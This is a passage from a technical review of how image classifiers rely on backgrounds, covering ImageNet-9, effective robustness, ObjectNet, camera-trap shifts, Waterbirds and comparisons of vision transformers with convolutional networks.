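Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations for the smaller gap. The first is that finer labels force a network to look at the object, since a lawn does not help distinguish dog breeds. Their experiment with 144 fine classes only weakly supports this. The gap was 13.3 points, against 15.6 with nine coarse labels. That 2.3-point improvement is small next to the 8.3-point difference between the two ResNet-50s, and it came with lower accuracy on the unmodified photographs.

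The second explanation is the amount of training data. As the training set grew from a quarter to four times the size of the smaller ImageNet-9 set, accuracy rose on every version of the test, but the gap stayed almost the same.

In another comparison from the same paper, a ResNet-50 trained on the smaller set scored 73.8% on own-class backgrounds and 53.6% on random-class ones, a gap of 20.2 points. With four times as many photographs, the gap was 14.3 points. This differs from the result for the series of training sets, and the lower learning rate (the size of each training step) used in that series may account for some of the disagreement. On the other scales, though, more data did not help here either. The error ratio rose from 1.77 to 2.42 and the log-odds gap from 0.89 to 1.06.

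The additional photographs mainly improved the network's recognition of objects. When a black silhouette replaced the object, the network trained on the smaller set recognised 42.2% of the images, and the one trained on four times the data recognised 55.8%. When a black rectangle covered the object's whole bounding box, the two were almost level, at 32.9% and 34.0%. The extra data made the network much better at using the object's outline but barely better at using the scene alone.

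Training on images with small adversarial distortions, a common way to make networks more stable, did not reduce the gap either. Xiao and colleagues reduced it from 20.2 points to almost exactly zero by pasting the training objects onto random-class backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the label. This network scored 71.5% on random-class backgrounds, about 18 points more than the network trained on the same number of ordinary photographs. On images without the object it scored about 15%, not far above guessing.

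Training on the pasted images lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. Some loss is expected when a network ignores the scene, and the images' rough edges may also have contributed. The experiment still shows that a convolutional network of fixed size can largely stop using the background if the background does not help predict the label in its training data.

In 2020, the researchers did not know why training on all of ImageNet halves the gap. They thought that photographs from the other 630 classes might matter, or that the nine classes needed more photographs than ImageNet contains.

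### Newer classifiers and other test images

The most accurate network in the 2020 table reached 80.0% on ImageNet. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested 40 classifiers with accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and hybrids of the two. Li made new test images rather than using ImageNet-9. They show eight kinds of object, such as cars, cats and airplanes, cut out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, and pasted onto eight kinds of background, such as grass, sea and buildings.

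A pairing assigns one background to each kind of object, for example the sea to trucks. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest of the 40,320 possible pairings, then compared the other half's accuracy on that pairing and on random ones. On new photographs, their average accuracy was 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. These averages cover the 14 classifiers whose number of correct answers barely changed when Li pasted objects back onto their own backgrounds, a check that limits the effect of the pasting.

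The weakest classifiers lost the most. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the drop was −0.91 on the first set of photographs and −0.80 on the new one, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exactly reversed. Unlike the trend on ImageNet-9, this one is hard to attribute to the percentage scale, because the accuracies here are mostly far from 0% and 100%. MobileNetV3-Small, the same design as the weakest ImageNet network in the 2020 table, fell from 33.1% to 23.2%, a log-odds drop of 0.49. On the same photographs, the average accuracy of the 18 classifiers that passed the check fell from 49.8% to 42.4%, a log-odds drop of 0.30.

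Some evidence suggests that more accurate classifiers are harder to mislead, but accuracy may not be the cause. Of the 20 classifiers not used to choose the pairing, the 15 trained on ImageNet alone dropped an average of 7.2 points on the new photographs, while the five trained on more data dropped 4.6. Data and accuracy probably rise together in this pool, and five classifiers are too few to separate their effects.

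The result also depends heavily on a few combinations of object and background. Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea produced the largest drops, and without those objects and backgrounds the largest remaining drop was only 3.0 points. An airplane in front of a building is plausible, since Li found a building in 37% of the COCO photographs that contain an airplane.

Li's comparison with plain grey backgrounds fits the pattern in the two ResNet-50s. For almost every combination, accuracy was lower on a real background than on grey, and the largest gain was about one point. Even a sky background lowered accuracy on airplanes by 5.5 points, while a building lowered it by 51.3. A suitable scene barely helped these classifiers, all trained to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but an unsuitable one could greatly reduce their accuracy. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) provides similar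 plain controls for ImageNet objects, with white, black and noise backgrounds alongside real scenes and textures. If accuracy falls on plain white, the cause cannot be a scene that suggests another class.

*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026), a study that uses ImageNet-9, gives a reason to be careful with rankings based on that dataset. It ran 72 networks, 24 of them standard ImageNet classifiers, on the dataset's pasted images to test a method for explaining predictions. The method starts from a blurred image and reveals two versions of a picture that differ only in their background. At each of nine stages, it records how much the difference in background changes the probability of the correct class.

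The ranking of the networks by the size of this reaction depended heavily on whether the whole picture sharpened at once or region by region, even though the networks and finished pictures were the same. For own-class against random-class backgrounds, the rank correlation between the two rankings was only 0.17. It rose to 0.86 when the measure counted only reactions in the same direction as the final difference between the complete images.

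## Accuracy trends across test sets and effective robustness

To separate robustness from higher overall accuracy, researchers can test many models on both an ordinary test set and a shifted one, whose photographs come from a different source or setting, and measure how the two accuracies are related. A model then counts as robust only if it is more accurate on the shifted set than other models with the same ordinary accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) applied this method to 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

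### Fitting the line

Each model becomes a point on a scatter plot, with its ordinary accuracy on the horizontal axis and its shifted accuracy on the vertical one. Taori and colleagues convert both axes to log-odds, which spreads out the crowded region near 100%. They then fit a straight line through the 78 standard models, which had only ImageNet's usual training set and no special technique for robustness. The line gives a baseline β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with ordinary accuracy x:

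logit β(x) = w × logit(x) + b, where logit(x) is the log-odds of x

The slope w and the intercept b come from the fit. Effective robustness is a model's height above the line, converted back to percentage points:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − β(accuracy on the ordinary set)

Taori and colleagues give the example of one model with accuracies of 80% and 75% on the two test sets and another with 90% and 76%. To complete the example, suppose the fitted line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.6.

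| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Log-odds | Log-odds on the line | Expected shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1.39 | 0.79 | 68.7% | 75% | +6.3 points |
| B | 90% | 2.20 | 1.60 | 83.2% | 76% | −7.2 points |

Model B gets slightly more of the shifted photographs right, but a typical model with the same ordinary accuracy would do much better. A slope of 1 means that the shift lowers every typical model's log-odds by the same amount, here 0.6, whatever its accuracy. The nine-class networks on ImageNet-9 nearly fit this pattern, as their log-odds gap stayed at about 1 from the weakest network to the strongest.

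A training technique may raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both the standard and shifted test sets, so high effective robustness can be useless by itself. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test set when a technique is added to a model.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure on other datasets with more than 3,000 trained models. It mostly used the probit scale, which is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve and behaves much like log-odds. For 219 models tested on ImageNetV2, a new test set that followed ImageNet's original collection process, the line predicting shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models (R² = 0.996).

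Changing a model's size, training time or penalty on large parameters moved it along the same line. So did training on anything from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Taori and colleagues found the same on ImageNetV2 when they trained on between 1/32 and 1/2 of ImageNet. Adding more photographs of the same kind raised accuracy on both test sets by about as much as expected from the line.

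### ObjectNet

ObjectNet is a better test of background reliance than ImageNetV2, whose backgrounds are much like ImageNet's. Paid online workers used a mobile app to photograph household objects in different rooms, at different rotations and from different viewpoints. The set has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of them also ImageNet classes. When it came out in 2019, the best classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet.

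The line still fits well on ObjectNet. Across the standard models, Taori and colleagues found an R² of 0.95 between accuracy on ObjectNet and accuracy on the same 113 classes of ImageNet. Most of the models clearly above the line were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, though not every such model was above it. Miller and colleagues added two zero-shot CLIP models, and both were above the line on ObjectNet and on every other shifted version of ImageNet in the comparison. DeepAugment, which trains models on heavily distorted images, gave no effective robustness on ObjectNet.

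Taori and colleagues list each model's effective robustness only for ImageNetV2, where the gains from extra data were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and the best of several networks trained on a billion Instagram photographs was about 1.5 points above. A ResNet-101 trained on Google's 300 million JFT images was 0.2 points below, so the number of images alone evidently did not determine effective robustness.

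Accuracy drops on ObjectNet partly because many of its photographs show several objects, and a classifier that names the chair instead of the hammer lying on it is marked wrong. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew boxes around the labelled objects in the 18,574 photographs from the shared classes and ran six convolutional networks on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole photographs. For bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. The gain was only 10 to 15 points over the accuracies first published for ObjectNet, which came from different code. Borji estimates that even if the boxes added 30 points to those published accuracies, a gap of at least 15 points to ImageNet would remain.

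Cropping removes the room, but also removes competing objects and makes the labelled one fill the frame, so the accuracy gain doesn't measure background reliance. The remaining gap can't come from distant surroundings, though the box still includes some background around the object. It more likely reflects unusual viewpoints, rotations and examples of each object, as well as hands partly covering it. Borji also found some wrong labels.

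Surroundings help classifiers on ImageNet. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) cut ImageNet photographs into 96,051 tight crops around single objects, each covering a third of the image on average. Accuracy was about 10% higher when each crop was extended outwards until it met another object's box. The wider crops exclude objects whose boxes overlap, which may make them somewhat easier, but the result is consistent with classifiers benefiting from familiar surroundings. In ObjectNet's cluttered rooms, surroundings seem to hurt accuracy more than they help.

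*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) tested large pretrained networks on ObjectNet and found that their improvements followed the same trend on Borji's cropped objects as on whole photographs, so the gains do not come only from coping better with clutter.

### Camera traps

Test sets from wildlife cameras come closer to changing only the background, because each fixed camera photographs the same patch of forest or grassland for months. Miller and colleagues used iWildCam, which has 182 classes, including "no animal". The training set has 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras, the ordinary test set has 8,154 from the same cameras, and the shifted test set has 42,791 from 48 other cameras. A network that has learned which species appear at which camera's location can use those associations on the ordinary test set but not on the shifted one.

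They trained ten convolutional architectures, both from scratch and by fine-tuning networks pretrained on ImageNet. They scored the models by macro F1, which averages F1 scores across species so that rare species count as much as common ones. F1 combines recall, the share of a species' photographs that the model identifies, with precision, the share of its predictions for that species that are correct.

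| Models | Number | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned after ImageNet pretraining | 66 | 0.881 |
| Trained from scratch on iWildCam | 63 | 0.536 |

Both fits are looser than those for ImageNet, perhaps partly because the score is noisy, as many species have ten or fewer test photographs. The fine-tuned models did better on both test sets and followed a different line from the models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that a network learns to ignore changes of viewpoint from ImageNet's more varied photographs, but they leave open whether the same is true of lighting, pose and background. The benefit depends on the task. On satellite images, both groups of models followed the same line.

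The fit also depends on how the ordinary test set is chosen. An earlier version of iWildCam split each camera's photographs at random between the training and ordinary test sets. Cameras shoot in bursts, so many test photographs showed the same animal in the same spot as a training photograph taken seconds earlier. The fine-tuned models all did well on this test but differed widely at new cameras, so the points formed an almost vertical line. The later version splits the photographs by date, which restores some of the relation between the two accuracies.

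### Moving along the line without changing the weight of the background

Even if accuracy on a test with new backgrounds closely follows a linear trend with standard test accuracy, more accurate models do not necessarily use the background less. Suppose a classifier tells cows from seals using two numbers, one that summarises the animal and one that summarises the scene. The scene number averages +1 for cows and −1 for seals, and the animal number averages +m for cows and −m for seals, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. A better network has a larger m because it gets more information from the animal. The best rule multiplies the animal number by m, adds the scene number and answers "cow" if the total is positive, so the scene has a weight of 1 whatever the value of m.

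In the shifted test, every cow is on a beach and every seal in a meadow. The accuracies follow from the normal distribution:

| m | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 96.4% | 75.6% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.4% |

On the probit scale, these four points lie almost on a straight line (R² = 0.99). The best model nearly closes the accuracy gap, yet it gives the scene exactly the same weight as the worst model does. Someone who saw only the two accuracies could easily conclude that better models had learned to ignore the scene.

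ObjectNet and iWildCam also change much more than the background. The new cameras in iWildCam differ in angle and lighting and photograph a different mix of species, and ObjectNet has new viewpoints and rotations. A model above the line may handle any of these changes better. A model that relies less on backgrounds could still be on the line if it handles rotated objects worse than its peers.

One test by Miller and colleagues isolates the background. They rendered 18 objects in a computer-generated scene, then changed only the type of texture behind them for the shifted test. The task was to estimate an object's position and orientation. Across 39 networks, the trend relating performance on the original and shifted tests had an R² of 0.975. But the textures in the training images were random, so they gave no information about the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows how well networks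 perform with unfamiliar backgrounds, not misleading ones.

Models can also differ meaningfully when R² is high. On one shifted version of CIFAR-10, a line with an R² of 0.981 still missed the models' accuracies by 2.2 points on average, because R² is high whenever the models range from very weak to very strong. That error is as large as the biggest effective robustness that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNetV2, and it could easily mask a moderate difference in background reliance.

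### Shifts that break the line

Under some distribution shifts, accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on the shifted one do not follow a linear trend. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from a new one. Networks with 95% accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on images from the new hospital.

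A simplified mathematical model gives one reason why a line can hold or fail. Miller and colleagues treat the two classes as clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions and consider classifiers that divide the space with a flat boundary. The shift scales the distance between the clouds by a factor α and the noise by a factor γ, and also pushes the clouds in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random push hardly ever lines up with the direction that the classifier uses, so its effect almost disappears:

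Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α ÷ γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. The slope α/γ depends only on the shift, so all classifiers fall on one line. The derivation requires the shift to be independent of the classifier. Moving cows to beaches violates this assumption for any classifier that has learned to use grass, because the shift reverses a feature the classifier relies on. Classifiers that give this feature more weight lose more accuracy.

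In the cow and seal example, the relation reverses when m stays at 1 and only the weight of the scene changes, so ordinary accuracy rises as shifted accuracy falls. A classifier that ignores the scene scores 84.1% on both tests. A classifier that gives the scene half the best weight scores 91.0% on the ordinary test and 67.3% on the shifted one, and one that gives it the full best weight scores 92.1% and 50.0%.

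Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were inversely related on several real datasets. In such cases, researchers who select models by in-distribution accuracy, as is common, will miss the most robust ones and may therefore fail to detect the inverse relation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to make the relation negative. Spurious cues can have the same effect when they crowd out the more complex features of the object.

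On Waterbirds, training details greatly changed a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy but barely changed its average accuracy. Ordinary accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how a model performs when a test reverses a cue.

A tight line could therefore mean that the models rely on the background to a similar degree, or that the shifted test does little to penalise it. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced a benchmark for spurious cues, supports the second explanation for several popular datasets. Its survey found that most datasets in DomainBed, a widely used suite for testing models in new settings, contain no deliberate link between setting and class that is reversed in the test set. The satellite images are similar, since the test photographs are from later years but do not reverse any correlation in the training set. Miller and colleagues found a tight line on a version of that dataset,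 with an R² of 0.984 across 162 models.

ObjectNet is harder to interpret as a test of background reliance because its varied rooms remove many of the usual pairings of object and scene but were not chosen to suggest a wrong class. Its trend line is good evidence that no standard ImageNet model of 2020 did far better in unfamiliar rooms than its ImageNet accuracy implied, but weaker evidence about what those models would do with a scene that suggests another class.

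### Baselines for models trained on different data

Effective robustness also becomes ambiguous when models have different training data, as in any comparison of CLIP with an ImageNet classifier. The ImageNet test set matches the classifier's training data but is already a shifted set for CLIP. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy may therefore understate how good the model is, which would make its baseline too low.

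Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of ordinary test set can reverse which models look more robust. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 image-text models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' trend line when the ordinary test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models' trend line when it was held-out YFCC photographs, so each group looked more robust when the ordinary test set did not match its training data.

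Suppose an ImageNet model scores 70% on ImageNet and 60% on YFCC, a YFCC model scores 60% on ImageNet and 70% on YFCC, and both score 58% on the shifted set. If we plot shifted accuracy against ImageNet accuracy on logit-scaled axes, a line of slope 1 through the ImageNet model predicts 47% on the shifted set for the YFCC model, which therefore appears to have 11 points of effective robustness. If we use YFCC accuracy instead and draw the line through the YFCC model, the ImageNet model appears to have the same 11 points.

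Shi and colleagues correct for this by using both ordinary accuracies, x and y, to predict the shifted one:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

The line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy is above it. In the invented example, a plane with equal weights would predict 58% for both models, so neither would have any effective robustness. To fit the plane, they also trained models on mixtures of the two datasets in varying proportions. YFCC has no class labels, so they made its test set by matching captions with ImageNet class names.

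They tested the correction on 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or mixtures of them. On the shifted set where the average error had been 2.2 points, the plane reduced it to just under 1 point. The apparent effective robustness of the ImageNet models fell from 3.9 points to 0.6. The correction also reduced the advantage of CLIP-like models over ImageNet models.

The method needs a test set that resembles each model's training data, and outsiders cannot build one for a model whose data are private, such as the original CLIP. Shi and colleagues handle only two training sets at a time because each additional one would require many more models to fit the baseline.

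With the correction, effective robustness estimates whether a model does better than its training data would suggest. Suppose a web collection contains many cows on beaches, and a model trained on it recognises them well. Its accuracy on the web test already reflects some of that skill, so the plane may count the skill as expected. For someone who only wants to know which model will recognise a cow on a beach, comparing the shifted accuracies directly is more useful.

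## Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Xiao and colleagues tested ten networks in 2020, all of them convolutional. Later studies compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, and some concluded that transformers rely less on backgrounds. Which architecture relies less on backgrounds, and by how much, depends on the pretraining data.

### How each design combines evidence

A vision transformer can link distant patches from its first layer. In a convolutional network, by contrast, the part of the image that can influence a feature, called its receptive field, grows with depth, according to *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026). Most transformers apply the same operations to the class token and the patches, according to *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026).

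The two architectures also differ in their last step. Suppose a cow covers 20 of an image's 196 patches and a field covers the other 176. A ResNet's averaging gives the field almost nine times the cow's weight, so the cow's features must be strong to compensate. A transformer's class token can instead give half its attention to the 20 cow patches. This suggests that transformers will rely less on the background if they have enough data to learn where to attend. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs* (2025) also stresses this need for data.

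Evidence on where transformers attend is easy to misread. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) compared each patch's final vector with the vector summarising the whole image (the class token in a transformer, the average of the patch vectors in a ResNet). The most similar patch lay inside the object's bounding box in 68.4% of images for a ResNet but only 42.7% for a vision transformer. The difference persisted when they trained a ViT-B/16 (the Base transformer with 16-pixel patches) and a ResNet-50 with identical settings.

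They conclude that transformers use background patches as a shortcut, but their masking test makes this doubtful. Hiding up to 70% of the patches, starting with those most similar to the class token, did not reduce the ViT-B/16's accuracy, while hiding the least similar patches reduced it by as much as 60%. If the background pixels in the most similar patches had been important evidence, hiding them should have reduced accuracy. A better explanation, which they also propose, is that attention spreads information about the object into the vectors of background patches. This can make a background patch resemble the class token, so the similarity does not measure background reliance.

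### The Waterbirds results and pretraining

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned transformers and ResNets on Waterbirds, in which 95% of the training birds appear on their usual background. The ResNets came from BiT, a family of large pretrained convolutional networks. Each design had one version pretrained on ImageNet and another on the much larger ImageNet-21k.

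They also measured consistency by pasting the same bird onto a water background and a land background and counting how often the prediction stayed the same. They included only birds that the model had classified correctly.

| Model | Parameters | Worst-group accuracy, ImageNet | Worst-group accuracy, ImageNet-21k | Consistency, ImageNet | Consistency, ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Tiny | 5.6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% | 71.1% | 77.6% |
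| Transformer, Small | 21.8 million | 46.7% | 85.5% | 74.3% | 93.3% |
| Transformer, Base | 86.1 million | 44.6% | 89.3% | 71.9% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-50x1 | 23.5 million | 63.5% | 75.1% | 78.7% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-101x1 | 42.5 million | 64.9% | 77.5% | 80.8% | 92.2% |
| ResNet-50x3 | 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% | 77.8% | 92.9% |

The Small transformer and the ResNet-50x1 are nearly the same size. The transformer led by 10.4 points on the worst group after ImageNet-21k pretraining but trailed by 16.8 points after ImageNet pretraining. The transformer scored 38.8 points higher with ImageNet-21k than with ImageNet, and the ResNet scored 11.6 points higher. The transformers pretrained on ImageNet alone, called DeiT, also used different data augmentation (random changes to the training images), which may explain some of the 38.8-point difference.

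Larger models helped mainly when pretrained on the larger dataset, ImageNet-21k. From the Tiny to the Base transformer, worst-group accuracy rose by 17.6 points after ImageNet-21k pretraining but by only 2.8 after ImageNet pretraining. The largest of the three ResNets was the best with ImageNet-21k and the worst with ImageNet.

The transformers' advantage is much smaller on consistency, which isolates the effect of the background better than worst-group accuracy does. After ImageNet-21k pretraining, the Base transformer led the ResNet-50x3 by 8.8 points on worst-group accuracy but by only 1.0 on consistency. Much of its worst-group lead probably came from recognising difficult birds better. The consistency scores may also be too high for all the models. The test used 11,788 pairs, the number of images in the Waterbirds training, validation and test sets combined, so it probably included birds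 from the training set.

The two families also differed in fine-tuning. The Base transformer had 2,000 training steps and the Small one 1,000, while the ResNets had 500 steps at a learning rate ten times lower. With 512 images per step, that is about 210, 110 and 50 passes through the training set. Ghosal and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning helped a transformer on the rare combinations of bird and background even after its average accuracy had levelled off. The ResNets might also have gained from longer training, although they already classified every training image correctly. Sagawa and colleagues showed that fine-tuning settings like these can change a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by tens of points.

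Ghosal and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to learning more from the few counterexamples. When they removed 90% of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, a ResNet's worst-group accuracy fell almost to chance, while a transformer's fell more gradually. They also tested the role of long-range attention by letting each patch attend only to nearby patches. Worst-group accuracy fell steadily as the limit tightened, until the model misclassified every image in the smallest group. This is weaker evidence that global attention helps, because they applied the limit only at test time, to a network trained without it.

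Transformers also outperformed convolutional networks on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender. After ImageNet-21k pretraining, the Base transformer's worst-group accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 89.8% for the ResNet-50x3. Because the spurious cue is gender rather than the background, this result is weak evidence about background reliance.

### Comparisons with matched size, data or training

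*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) included newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt, which takes many of its components and training methods from transformers. It also included Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows that shift from layer to layer. All the models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the Base versions of ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT have almost the same number of parameters.

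The table shows their results on ImageNet-9. The last two columns are computed from the accuracies.

| Model | Parameters | Own-class background | Random-class background | Gap | Error ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50x1 | 25 million | 83.21% | 76.20% | 7.0 points | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| BiT ResNet-152x4 | 936 million | 81.16% | 75.33% | 5.8 points | 1.31 | 0.34 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 million | 93.95% | 90.42% | 3.5 points | 1.58 | 0.50 |
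| ConvNeXt-XL | 348 million | 95.23% | 92.30% | 2.9 points | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 92.35% | 88.00% | 4.3 points | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 million | 94.05% | 90.05% | 4.0 points | 1.67 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | 87 million | 90.94% | 86.47% | 4.5 points | 1.49 | 0.45 |
| Swin-L | 195 million | 92.99% | 88.47% | 4.5 points | 1.64 | 0.55 |

Pinto and colleagues concluded that ConvNeXt models rely on backgrounds even less than transformers. This is true in percentage points, but ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 both have a log-odds gap of 0.50. Sampling error is roughly ±0.08 at these accuracies, so the log-odds gaps are too imprecise to distinguish ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin. The older ResNets have the largest gaps in percentage points and the smallest in log-odds. But their accuracies may be underestimated, because the main experiments used the same image preparation for every model. With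 the preparation recommended for each model, the largest ResNet's ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.2% to 84.5%.

The same researchers tested whether attention protects a model from shortcuts in general. They placed a handwritten digit beside a small photograph, so that either one was enough to determine the label, and fine-tuned the models on these pairs. After training, randomly replacing the photograph barely changed accuracy, while replacing the digit reduced it to about chance. Both transformers and convolutional networks had learned the digit and almost nothing about the photograph. The Large ViT was a slight exception, and its accuracy fell to 95.7% with random photographs.

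Pinto and colleagues matched pretraining data but let each family keep its usual training recipe. In 2021, Bai and colleagues instead trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT of similar size with the same recipe. According to the summary in *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), the transformer still did better on corrupted images, stylised images and photographs that are hard for ResNets, but not on adversarial distortions. Pinto and colleagues object that this recipe cut the transformer's training from 300 to 100 epochs and removed some of its usual augmentation, which greatly reduced its accuracy. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) also used one recipe for both designs. Neither of these same-recipe comparisons tested the models on misleading backgrounds.

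*Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) compared five pairs of ConvNeXt and Swin models of nearly equal size and ImageNet accuracy. ConvNeXt was more accurate than Swin in every pair on computer-generated images of varied objects. Larger models and more training data helped both families.

A transformer did best in a more direct test of background reliance, which used video. *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (2025) pairs recordings of wild animals with recordings of the empty background. All the models lost accuracy when the test videos came from new camera locations, but a multi-scale transformer lost the least. The ratio of its accuracy on background alone to its accuracy with the animals was about 30% lower than that of a single-frame ResNet-50 and 13% lower than that of a video ResNet-50. The transformer is a much newer design than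 the ResNets, so its advantage may not come from attention.

Li tested 40 classifiers, including both vision transformers and convolutional networks. If some architectures handled misleading backgrounds much better than others, the classifiers should rank differently on the hardest combination of objects and backgrounds. Li found 127 pairs of classifiers on the first set of photographs, and 79 on the new one, in which one classifier was reliably more accurate than the other across all backgrounds. None of these leads clearly reversed on the hardest combination.

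### Objects on increasingly unrelated backgrounds

The broadest recent test covers 17 convolutional networks and 18 transformers, including CLIP's image encoder. Bersch and colleagues built its dataset, ImageNet-OOC1k, from ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled the holes with a neural network and checked the results by eye. They then pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 of these backgrounds, producing 953,862 images.

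Instead of the two kinds of background in ImageNet-9, ImageNet-OOC1k has a graded scale of how unrelated the object and background are. An ImageNet classifier's last layer holds one vector of weights, u, for each class, and classes that the network finds similar have vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between classes i and j is

distance(i, j) = 1 − cosine of the angle between uᵢ and uⱼ

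Bersch and colleagues put the distances between classes from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they ranked the object classes by distance from the class that originally appeared there. If the background originally showed a hen, an object of rank 10 might be another bird, while one of rank 950 would be something unrelated.

Accuracy fell with distance for all 35 models. It was about 9 to 19 points lower at the 25 furthest ranks than at the 25 nearest, with an average drop of 14.5. Adjusting for placement, scale and the general difficulty of each background and cut-out reduced the average drop to 9.9 points, so these factors explain about a third of it. Accuracy still fell with distance in every model after the adjustment.

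Individual backgrounds differed widely from the smooth average. For 76 of the 260, accuracy rose with distance, at least weakly. Most of the strong declines occurred with natural scenes, while rises were more common with places such as rooms and streets. When Bersch and colleagues instead measured distance by visual similarity between example images, or by the number of steps between classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, accuracy fell at first and then rose again. The steady decline therefore applies to distance as image classifiers represent it, which may differ from how people would judge it.

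Their paper doesn't analyse the decline by model size, accuracy or pretraining data, but its appendix includes some relevant figures. The researchers recalculated the decline for eight models using distances from other classifiers, to check that the result did not depend on reusing a model's own weights.

| Model | Decline with other classifiers' distances |
|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 14.2 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 8.8 points |
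| ViT-L/16 | 9.4 points |
| ViT-B/16, higher resolution | 8.7 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 14.0 points |
| ResNet-50 | 10.5 points |
| ResNet-101 | 10.9 points |
| EfficientNet-B3 (convolutional) | 11.9 points |

The Small transformer declined much more than the Base one, but the Large one was no better than the Base. On a sample of the pasted images, the Small, Base and Large models scored 46.3%, 57.2% and 58.7%. Percentage-point differences are barely compressed in this middle range, so the difference between Small and Base is probably real. The Base transformer with 32-pixel patches declined about as much as the Small one. The differences among the transformers are as large as those between the transformers and the convolutional networks in the table.

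Six ResNets and EfficientNets that were not used to define the distances declined by an average of 17.2 points, while 21 models from other families declined by an average of 13.3. Those 21 include six ConvNeXts and two older convolutional networks as well as transformers, so the difference does not show an advantage for attention. On the log-odds scale, the steepest fitted decline of any model was only 1.7 times the shallowest.

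Background-only accuracy does not separate transformers from convolutional networks either. On average, six representative models named the missing object in 13.3% of the empty scenes, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. BEiT, a family of transformers, and ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks, scored highest, while CLIP and the older convolutional networks scored lowest. Pretraining data could explain this pattern, since the newer families are often trained on more of it, but Bersch and colleagues did not separate its effect from that of architecture.

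### Objects that the patches recognise and the prediction misses

A transformer's internal vectors can show whether it detected the object in an image it misclassified. Bersch and colleagues tested this on 75,000 of the pasted images by applying ViT-B/16's final classifier to each patch's vector, a method known as the logit lens. They called an error "found-but-lost" if at least 20 of the 196 patches predicted the correct class but the class token did not.

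These cases made up 14.1% of all images and about a third of the errors. The correct class was usually a close second, and it was among the class token's top five in 98.7% of them. In the final layer, the patches moved further towards the object's class while the class token moved away from it. The class token seems to combine the evidence badly in these images.

A patch can predict the right class without showing the object. The cut-outs covered about 10% of the background image on average, or roughly 20 patches, but about 142 patches predicted the right class in the clearest correct cases and 54 in the found-but-lost cases. Many of these patches must show only background. This fits the masking result of Shi, Yu and Yang, in which information about the object spreads across the image. In found-but-lost cases, the spread seems to stop partway.

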